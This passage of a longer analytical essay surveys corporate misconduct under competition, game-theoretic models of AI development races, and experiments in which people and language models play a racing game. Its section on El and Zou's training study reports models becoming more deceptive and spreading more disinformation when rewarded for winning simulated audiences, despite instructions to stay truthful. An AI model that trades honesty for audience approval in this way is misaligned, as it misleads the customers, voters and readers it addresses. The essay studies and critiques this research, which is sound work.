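When Branson complained to British Airways' directors in December 1991, the airline and its chairman, Lord King, accused him of inventing the story for publicity. He sued them for libel. In January 1993 they apologised in court and agreed to pay £500,000 to Branson, £110,000 to Virgin, and legal costs of about £3 million.

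These damages were for calling Branson a liar, so they don't measure how much business Virgin lost. Virgin later claimed £29 million over the use of its computer data, but settled in 1995 for £265,000 and had to pay British Airways' legal costs. By the estimates in *Flying by the seat of his pants* (Jackson, 1995), Virgin ended up paying British Airways about £385,000 more than it received. Jackson thought that British Airways had behaved far below the standards of a large public company, but that it was unclear how seriously its conduct had damaged Virgin.

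Basham swore that he had never acted without the board's knowledge or approval. British Airways' lawyer told the court that its directors had not taken part in any concerted campaign. Because the parties settled, no judge decided who was right. King apologised again in public, and the airline set up a board committee to oversee a new code of conduct, according to Cayman Compass' *King apologises to Virgin* (1993). The airline would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

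Overeager staff may have acted without orders, as National's executives had claimed their own salesmen did. Basham also had an obvious reason to share the blame with his employers. But if British Airways did pay private investigators, somebody with a budget must have approved it, though not necessarily a director.

### Did competitors resist the same pressure?

Records from the time can show the order in which people made decisions, which is very hard to learn from statistics. In 2013, for example, Boeing employees were worrying about the cost of pilot training, three years before the company removed MCAS from the manual. Tolstedt's regional managers warned her about the sales targets while she still had time to lower them.

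But, as at Massey, investigators usually choose a company because something has already gone wrong. Suppose 100 banks set harsh sales targets and employees at five of them open fake accounts. Investigators at all five would name the targets as a cause. Their reports would be much the same if employees at all 100 banks had cheated. To find out how dangerous the targets are, we also need to know about the other 95 banks.

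Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, also updated an existing plane to make the A320neo, which has had no comparable crashes. However, the original A320 was two decades newer than the first 737 and had more room under its wings for large engines, so Airbus had less need of software like MCAS. Airbus also had misconduct of its own. In 2020 it agreed to pay €3.6 billion to settle investigations in France, Britain and the United States into bribery to win business. Competition between the two companies may have encouraged a different kind of misconduct at each.

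Other banks also sold accounts and credit cards through their branches. After the Wells Fargo scandal, regulators asked dozens of firms to examine their own sales practices, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Comparing regions within Wells Fargo is more informative than comparing banks, because the regions sold the same products under the same targets and rankings system. Misconduct was much more common in some regions than in others, and some senior managers fought to lower the targets. This suggests that the targets made misconduct more likely, but that local managers still had a good deal of influence over how much of it happened.

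Even this comparison relies partly on reported misconduct. The share of accounts that customers put money into is a better measure, because the bank could calculate it for every region whether or not anyone had complained. Roadside sensors in Europe similarly measured emissions from both Volkswagen's cars and its competitors'.

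## Mathematical models of AI races

No race to AGI has finished yet, so economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of one. In these models, whoever reaches AGI first wins a large prize, and hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely. In most of them, the catastrophe hurts everyone. Despite these shared assumptions, some authors conclude that rivals are bound to race, while others conclude that stopping can be in each rival's own interest.

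### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

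A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means ability matters much more than corner-cutting.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses:

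*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Both extra teams and extra enmity make everyone less careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
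|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger because a team that can see a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

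However, adding teams can slightly reduce the danger if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when *μ* and *e* are both low.

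No team in this model can stay out of the race or persuade the others to stop. One of them always builds the AI, so the only open question is how carefully that team builds it.

### Copying whoever is winning

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which teams copy successful rivals instead of calculating their best choice. In every round, a team either pays for safety precautions or ignores them and moves *s* times as fast. A team that wins after ignoring them throughout loses everything with probability *p*.

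When the final prize is very large compared with earnings along the way, all the teams would be better off behaving safely if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When *p* is between the two thresholds, teams drift into unsafe behaviour and end up worse off than if they had all behaved safely. Adding teams that start safely and then copy their rival's last move does not help, although such strategies often sustain cooperation in other repeated games.

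A disaster in this model ruins only the team that took the risk. The model is therefore better suited to a company that might destroy itself with a dangerous product than to one that might destroy everybody.

### More firms, and a race that nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

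They also found that when the number of firms exceeds a critical value, each firm expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, but all of them still race. With fewer firms, each expects to gain.

A calculation simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm's chance of finishing first is its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe is the share of its own money that it spends on safety. A safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 20. If *x* is the share of its money that each of *n* firms spends on speed, then in equilibrium:

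*x*/(1 − *x*) = (10/30) × (*n* − 1)/*n*

In the table, the last column is what a firm would get if it dropped out and the others carried on as before.

| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff from dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 1.4 | −2.9 |
| 3 | 18% | −0.9 | −3.6 |
| 5 | 21% | −2.6 | −4.2 |

With three firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome that gives them all a payoff of zero. But a firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize and still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe. As Dziuda put it in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

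Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examined four kinds of policy, each of which can help in some markets:

- **Consolidation.** Mergers reduce the number of firms, and with it the pressure to hurry.
- **Control of resources.** Giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number the effect reverses, so limits on computing power are more likely to help in a crowded market.
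- **Commitment.** If one firm can bind itself to spend more on safety, its rivals slow down too.
- **A cautious public project.** A government project that puts safety first offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

A firm can benefit from its own commitment to slow down. In the calculation with two firms, each spends 14 percent of its money on speed. If one binds itself to spend only 7 percent, the other does best by cutting its own spending to 11 percent. The chance of catastrophe drops from 14 to 9 percent, and the payoff of the firm that committed rises from 1.4 to 1.8. But its rival's payoff rises to 3.6, so each firm would rather the other committed first. The promise also has to be binding, because once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would gain by breaking its promise.

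Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that this could explain why AI companies ask for regulation, since a rule for the whole industry relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up. They may also ask for it because they want to raise their rivals' costs.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often say that AI companies, or the United States and China, are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they are depends on the size of the prize and the size and likelihood of the catastrophe.

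Suppose two developers, A and B, can each build AGI. Whoever builds it, it ends in catastrophe with probability 0.5, and a catastrophe gives everyone a payoff of −20. A safe AGI is worth 10 to the developer that builds it first and nothing to the other. A lone builder expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. If A abstains while B builds, A expects −10. If both race, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects 0.25 × 10 − 10 = −7.5.

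| | B abstains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, −5 |
| A races | −5, −10 | −7.5, −7.5 |

Each player does best by doing what the other does, and both prefer that they both abstain, so the game is a stag hunt. A should abstain if it thinks the probability that B will abstain is greater than one-third.

Now raise the prize to 30:

| | B abstains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, 5 |
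| A races | 5, −10 | −2.5, −2.5 |

A gains by racing whatever B does, so trust is no longer enough. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

In general, let *q* be the probability of catastrophe, *D* its cost and *V* the prize. Abstaining together is stable only if a lone builder would expect to lose:

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*V*

If *q* is 0.5 and *D* is 20, the game changes when the prize reaches 20. If the prize is above 40, each side would prefer a race to mutual restraint, even after accounting for the catastrophe. Neither side would then gain from an agreement to stop, however much it might benefit everyone else.

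For a given prize *V*, the game is a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe, *q*, is above *V*/(*V* + *D*). This threshold is one-third for a prize of 10 and 60 percent for a prize of 30. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, uses the same reasoning to answer people who think restraint makes sense only if doom is more likely than not. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a probability above 10 percent is enough.

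Fear of losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, because a player can't lose to a rival who has abstained. But it does raise the amount of trust required. If A loses 10 when B builds safe AGI, the first table is still a stag hunt, but A now needs to be at least 50 percent sure that B will abstain.

These payoffs are the decision-maker's own. A reader replied to the post that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A chief executive who believed that might see the race as a prisoner's dilemma even if his shareholders saw it as a stag hunt.

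### Why a shared loss can drop out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not make competitors in a race for AGI more careful. In the column where B races, A expects to lose 10 from a catastrophe whether it races or not, so the loss cannot affect its choice, which depends only on the 2.5 it can expect from the prize.

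In Tan's model the first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI has a value *V*, costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability *π*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value, and a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. Their payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Each wants to lead when the first payoff is larger. The term with *D* is the same in both, so it cancels out, and leading is better when:

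*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

But the leader expects to come out ahead overall only when:

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*)

If *π* is 0.5, *D* is 20, *I* is 1 and the follower gets nothing, these thresholds are 2 and 22. When the value of AGI is between them, both players rush to deploy it even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to 40, the upper threshold rises to 42 and the lower one stays at 2, so a greater danger widens the range.

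He also considered players who each believe that they are more careful than their rival. Leading then has an extra attraction, which he calls the saviour premium:

*D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)

Suppose a company thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.5 and its rival's with probability 0.4. With *D* at 20, the premium is 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the company would deploy even an AGI that was worth nothing to it. In this case, a worse catastrophe speeds up the race. Two companies can each believe that their own AGI is safer than the other's, although at least one must be wrong.

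Tan's result assumes that the follower's payoff always includes the risk from a rival's AGI, so no outcome exists in which both players hold back. Tan defends this by saying he is modelling a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other is accelerating. In the tables above, this amounts to deleting the column in which B abstains.

He also assumes that joining the race doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. If the prize is again 10, but two racers hurry each other and raise the probability of catastrophe from a lone builder's 0.5 to 0.7, each racer expects 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 20 = −12.5, which is worse than the −10 from abstaining. A would then abstain even if it knew that B would race. With these payoffs, the same is true whenever the probability with two racers is above 0.6. Most people who worry about AI races think that competition makes companies less careful, so this assumption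 is hard to accept as a general rule.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the winner had to share the prize, companies would have less reason to hurry, but in the example above the suicide region would disappear only if the follower received about 48 percent of it. If the leader had to pay privately for a catastrophe, the loss would no longer cancel out. Tan accepts that nobody can collect damages after an extinction, but thinks that liability imposed beforehand would still deter unsafe deployment, because the same failures of control could cause smaller disasters.

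### Countries that can still hold back

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled a race between two countries, one of which is certain to develop AGI. Each country chooses between a normal and an accelerated programme. The country that is first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

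When its rival doesn't accelerate, a country that does so raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this is worth more than the danger:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. Accelerating is then worth 2. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and if *c* is 3, they are in a stag hunt.

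Abraham and colleagues agree with Tan that a country should accelerate if its rival does, because it will incur *c* either way. But they let countries choose before the race has started, so *c* can deter a country from starting one, which it can't do in Tan's model. The timing of an agreement therefore matters, because the same two countries might keep a promise not to start a race but be unable to stop one already under way.

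They also studied countries that choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to one strategy, restraint is stable when:

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

*C* is what a country earns in a round when both hold back, and *F* is what it would earn by accelerating alone. With *c* at 1, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. If *p* is 0.9, restraint is stable when *C* exceeds *F* by just 0.11, but if *p* is 0.5, *C* must exceed *F* by 1. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI still seems far away. However, a country that accelerates may well earn more from its AI products in the meantime, and these short-term profits would make *C* − *F* negative and restraint harder.

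Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) went further and argued that a country could want to stop even if its rival did not. Their paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant area. A win by a racing state carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses removes the risk from its own programme. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C*. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence is *σ*, and when it is high, a small advantage matters less.

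For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds for *C*:

| | Pausing is the best reply to a pause if *C* is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. Above the higher threshold, each state pauses out of self-interest, so they don't need an agreement.

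Tan's argument fails here because a state that pauses can still win. In the first row of the table, it has an 18 percent chance of building superintelligence before a racing rival, and if it does, its superintelligence is safe. Pausing therefore reduces the risk of catastrophe even while the rival races, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when comparing pausing with racing. The 18 percent chance is a generous assumption if a moratorium means stopping work altogether, since a state that has stopped should not win.

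States with unequal capabilities face a different problem. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, *C* is 2, and the stronger state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The stronger state pauses because it expects to win anyway, but the weaker one races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

Roussel and colleagues present their model as departing from the 2013 model by allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of the prize. The 2013 model already allows this, because only the relative sizes of its three payoffs matter. If a safe victory is worth 1, a defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, the equivalent enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), so a terrible catastrophe is equivalent to low enmity. The stag hunt arises because states in the newer model must either race or pause, whereas teams in the 2013 model can always reduce safety a little further.

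Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes to show that a moratorium is becoming more realistic. These are evidence that people are more worried than they were in 2023, but they don't show whether any government puts *C* above 1.6 or would act on its own estimate.

All these games also treat the rival's choice as given. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a country that races as a precaution may bring about what it was guarding against.

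### Rivals who watch each other

Companies can also speed up or slow down in response to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of their top speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

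Suppose that when both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year, and that safety research moves at half that speed. If the danger is constant once they pass the safety threshold, both firms are better off keeping pace with safety research when the risk exceeds about 5 percent a year, because that is the growth they give up by going at half speed. But they may race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh found that at low levels of risk the firms race, at intermediate levels either racing or keeping pace with safety research can sustain itself, and at high levels only keeping pace can.

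A high enough risk deters racing in this model, because the danger depends on the more advanced firm. A firm with a clear lead can reduce the danger by pausing until its rival catches up. Players in Tan's model cannot reduce it this way, because each expects the other to deploy if it waits.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, since a firm can then gain a larger lead before its rival responds. This appears to contradict the 2013 model's finding that ignorance makes everyone safer. In that model, teams choose their level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change course, so the same information lets each firm check that the other is holding back.

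*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before long, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going on. If they find out slowly enough, or if each has too little confidence that its rival is rational enough to stop, they may race until disaster strikes. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

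### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

In these models, companies go too fast because they are in a contest and because part of the danger they create falls on others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much each cause contributes.

His model follows three AI companies from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this transition takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they share a limit on the fraction of computing power used to make AI more capable, chosen to suit the companies themselves, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 percent.

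If we remove the contest and leave the externality, more than 90 percent of this difference in risk disappears. But the contest's share of the difference depends on which we remove first, because the two reinforce each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also more easily tempted by the prize. Averaging over both orders, Gan attributes 65 percent of the difference to the contest. This share is 44 percent if the race carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent.

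These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would go that fast. He also assumed that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, a rate he chose so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research achieved nothing, going slowly would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer.

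The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent, but limiting speed lowers it far more.

Companies would slow down to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, provided each had to publish its discoveries immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would make every company's AI more dangerous, including its own. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

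### Speed as the only weapon

Most of these models let rivals hurt each other only by going faster. They leave out sabotage, such as hacking rivals, spreading false stories or cutting off supplies, although sabotage is central to the economics of promotion contests.

Han and colleagues come closest to modeling teams that sabotage rivals to get ahead. In one version of their model, safe teams can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but this also slows them down. In an example with a 75 percent chance of disaster, unsafe teams made up 34 percent of the population when safe teams could do this, and 90 percent when safe teams could only help each other go faster. But where the risk is low enough to be worth taking, slowing rivals down holds back useful innovation. Han and colleagues mention that a team might attack a rival's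 computers just to get ahead, but they did not model this.

Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals in which the United States and China would cooperate because each could sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. The threat would deter cheating, as retaliation does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as long as each country could detect the other's cheating in time to act on it.

In the 2013 model, ordinary sabotage could be dangerous even when it doesn't change who wins. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. It then chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If its rival steals or destroys enough of its work to halve the lead, the leader still wins, but it cuts its safety to 0.3 to stay in front, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

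## Experiments on AI races with people and language models

### A race between two companies

Mathematical models of AI races depend on assumptions about how developers respond to one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond by having pairs of strangers race each other online. The results supported neither of the main preregistered predictions. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a taste for gambling did not predict who would take risks in the race. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development comes from later exploratory analysis.

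Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished the experiment. Each represented a company, and in every round both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a company forward 1 step, and an unsafe move took it forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points straight away. Each cell gives A's points first:

| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
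| A plays safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A plays unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner, but not a loser, could then lose everything. The probability was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Someone who won after playing unsafe half the time therefore had a 5, 30 or 45 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

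From the second round on, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time in the 60 and 90 percent risk versions, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent version. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version later, after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted. They ran the three versions on different dates, and 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The lower risk may therefore not explain the extra unsafe play. The difference was not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other.

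The rules may explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. The next table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always play safe | Both always play unsafe | One unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A player who makes one unsafe move beats a rival who makes none, and wins the whole prize instead of half. Even in the 90 percent version, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. In the 10 percent version, two players who always play unsafe earn slightly more than two who always play safe, so "unsafe" play there was hardly a mistake.

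### Copying a rival and falling behind

The clearest exploratory result is that people copied each other. In the fullest regression, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of playing unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). A player with a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have a 65 percent chance after an unsafe one.

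The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) for playing unsafe, so someone with an even chance of playing unsafe when level would have a 57 percent chance when one step behind. But this result is only just significant, and without adjusting for what people chose in the first round, it is not significant (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). People who had just played unsafe against a safe rival were instead slightly more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead.

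Both results are weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had chosen in advance, which allows each pair its own general tendency to play unsafe. The coefficient for copying falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057), and the one for a step of lead is −0.286 (*p* = 0.064). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks. The researchers also warned that none of these coefficients isolates cause and effect, because each move depends on everything that happened before it.

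People who fall behind may take more risks, but the game's rules gave them an unusual reason to. A player too far behind to catch up could play unsafe at no risk and earn extra points every round. An accident could still ruin an AI company that is losing.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. Participants also risked only their own earnings, whereas in most mathematical models of AI races a catastrophe hurts everyone.

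### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

People played unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The models also responded differently to risk. The next table shows how often five of them played unsafe over the whole race and, for comparison, how often people did from the second round on.

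| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, so its low average doesn't mean it was cautious in general. Two identical players also earn the most this way, because always playing unsafe earns slightly more at 10 percent and far less at 90.

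GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to people's, but it may not have played like them. Pham and colleagues sorted the races by sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 followed only two, both starting with two safe moves. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the two companies.

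A model's instructions could affect its play more than anything in the game. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from very cautious to very bold. Replacing the most cautious executive with the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But people's attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

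The researchers also ran races between three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding companies had no consistent effect. However, each combination of model, risk and number of companies had only ten races, and the points for each move changed with the number of companies.

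If the instructions didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was behind, 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in first. If they described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, with unsafe play 50 percent of the time in last place and 63 percent in first. The researchers suspected this happened because unsafe moves put companies in front, so the leaders were mostly those that had already been taking risks. The same problem affects comparisons between first and last place in the human data.

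It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Stronger models would probably do better, but a model can give a sensible-looking answer without following the race.

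### Training models to win an audience

Companies can also train a model to beat its rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes and attention in simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who each explained what they thought and picked a pitch. El and Zou then used two training methods:

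- **Rejection fine-tuning** trains the model to write more pitches like the one that most customers chose, and discards the other.
- **Text feedback** does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each customer thought of the two pitches.

The researchers used 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing, and the same numbers of candidates and news stories. A third model, GPT-4o, then checked each message for false claims and other harmful content.

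El and Zou reported that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models did this even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful.

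The 6.3 percent "increase in sales" means that customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's 56.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be a tie. Some of the paired figures come from different experiments. The 6.3 percent comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0 percent from Llama with text feedback. In the election result, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen.

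The next table uses text feedback throughout, so that each row describes a single trained model.

| | How often the audience preferred the trained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
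| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000, which could easily be chance. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss as chance, but Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. Some of the errors were minor, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the news report gave it as "at least 78".

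Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though customers hardly preferred them. Training may simply have made the model more careless with facts. El and Zou could have tested this by training another model on randomly chosen pitches, but they compared the trained models only with untrained ones and with each other.

An editor commenting on *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, mocked the "spurious precision" of figures such as 188.6 percent. The complaint is fair, since that number describes one model in one setting. El and Zou pointed out that real customers, unlike their simulated ones, can look things up and punish a seller who invents facts. They got broadly similar results with a second simulated audience, and people mostly agreed with the 100 GPT-4o judgements they checked. But neither check shows how real customers would respond.

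The experiment is also weaker evidence about rivalry than its title suggests. A company with no competitors could train a model the same way, by keeping whichever pitch its customers liked better. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's theory of unmeasured tasks fits the problem better, because the training rewarded popularity, which is easy to measure, and gave no weight to accuracy.

### Rival vending machines

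Stronger models have competed in simulated businesses. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI models run businesses, made *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

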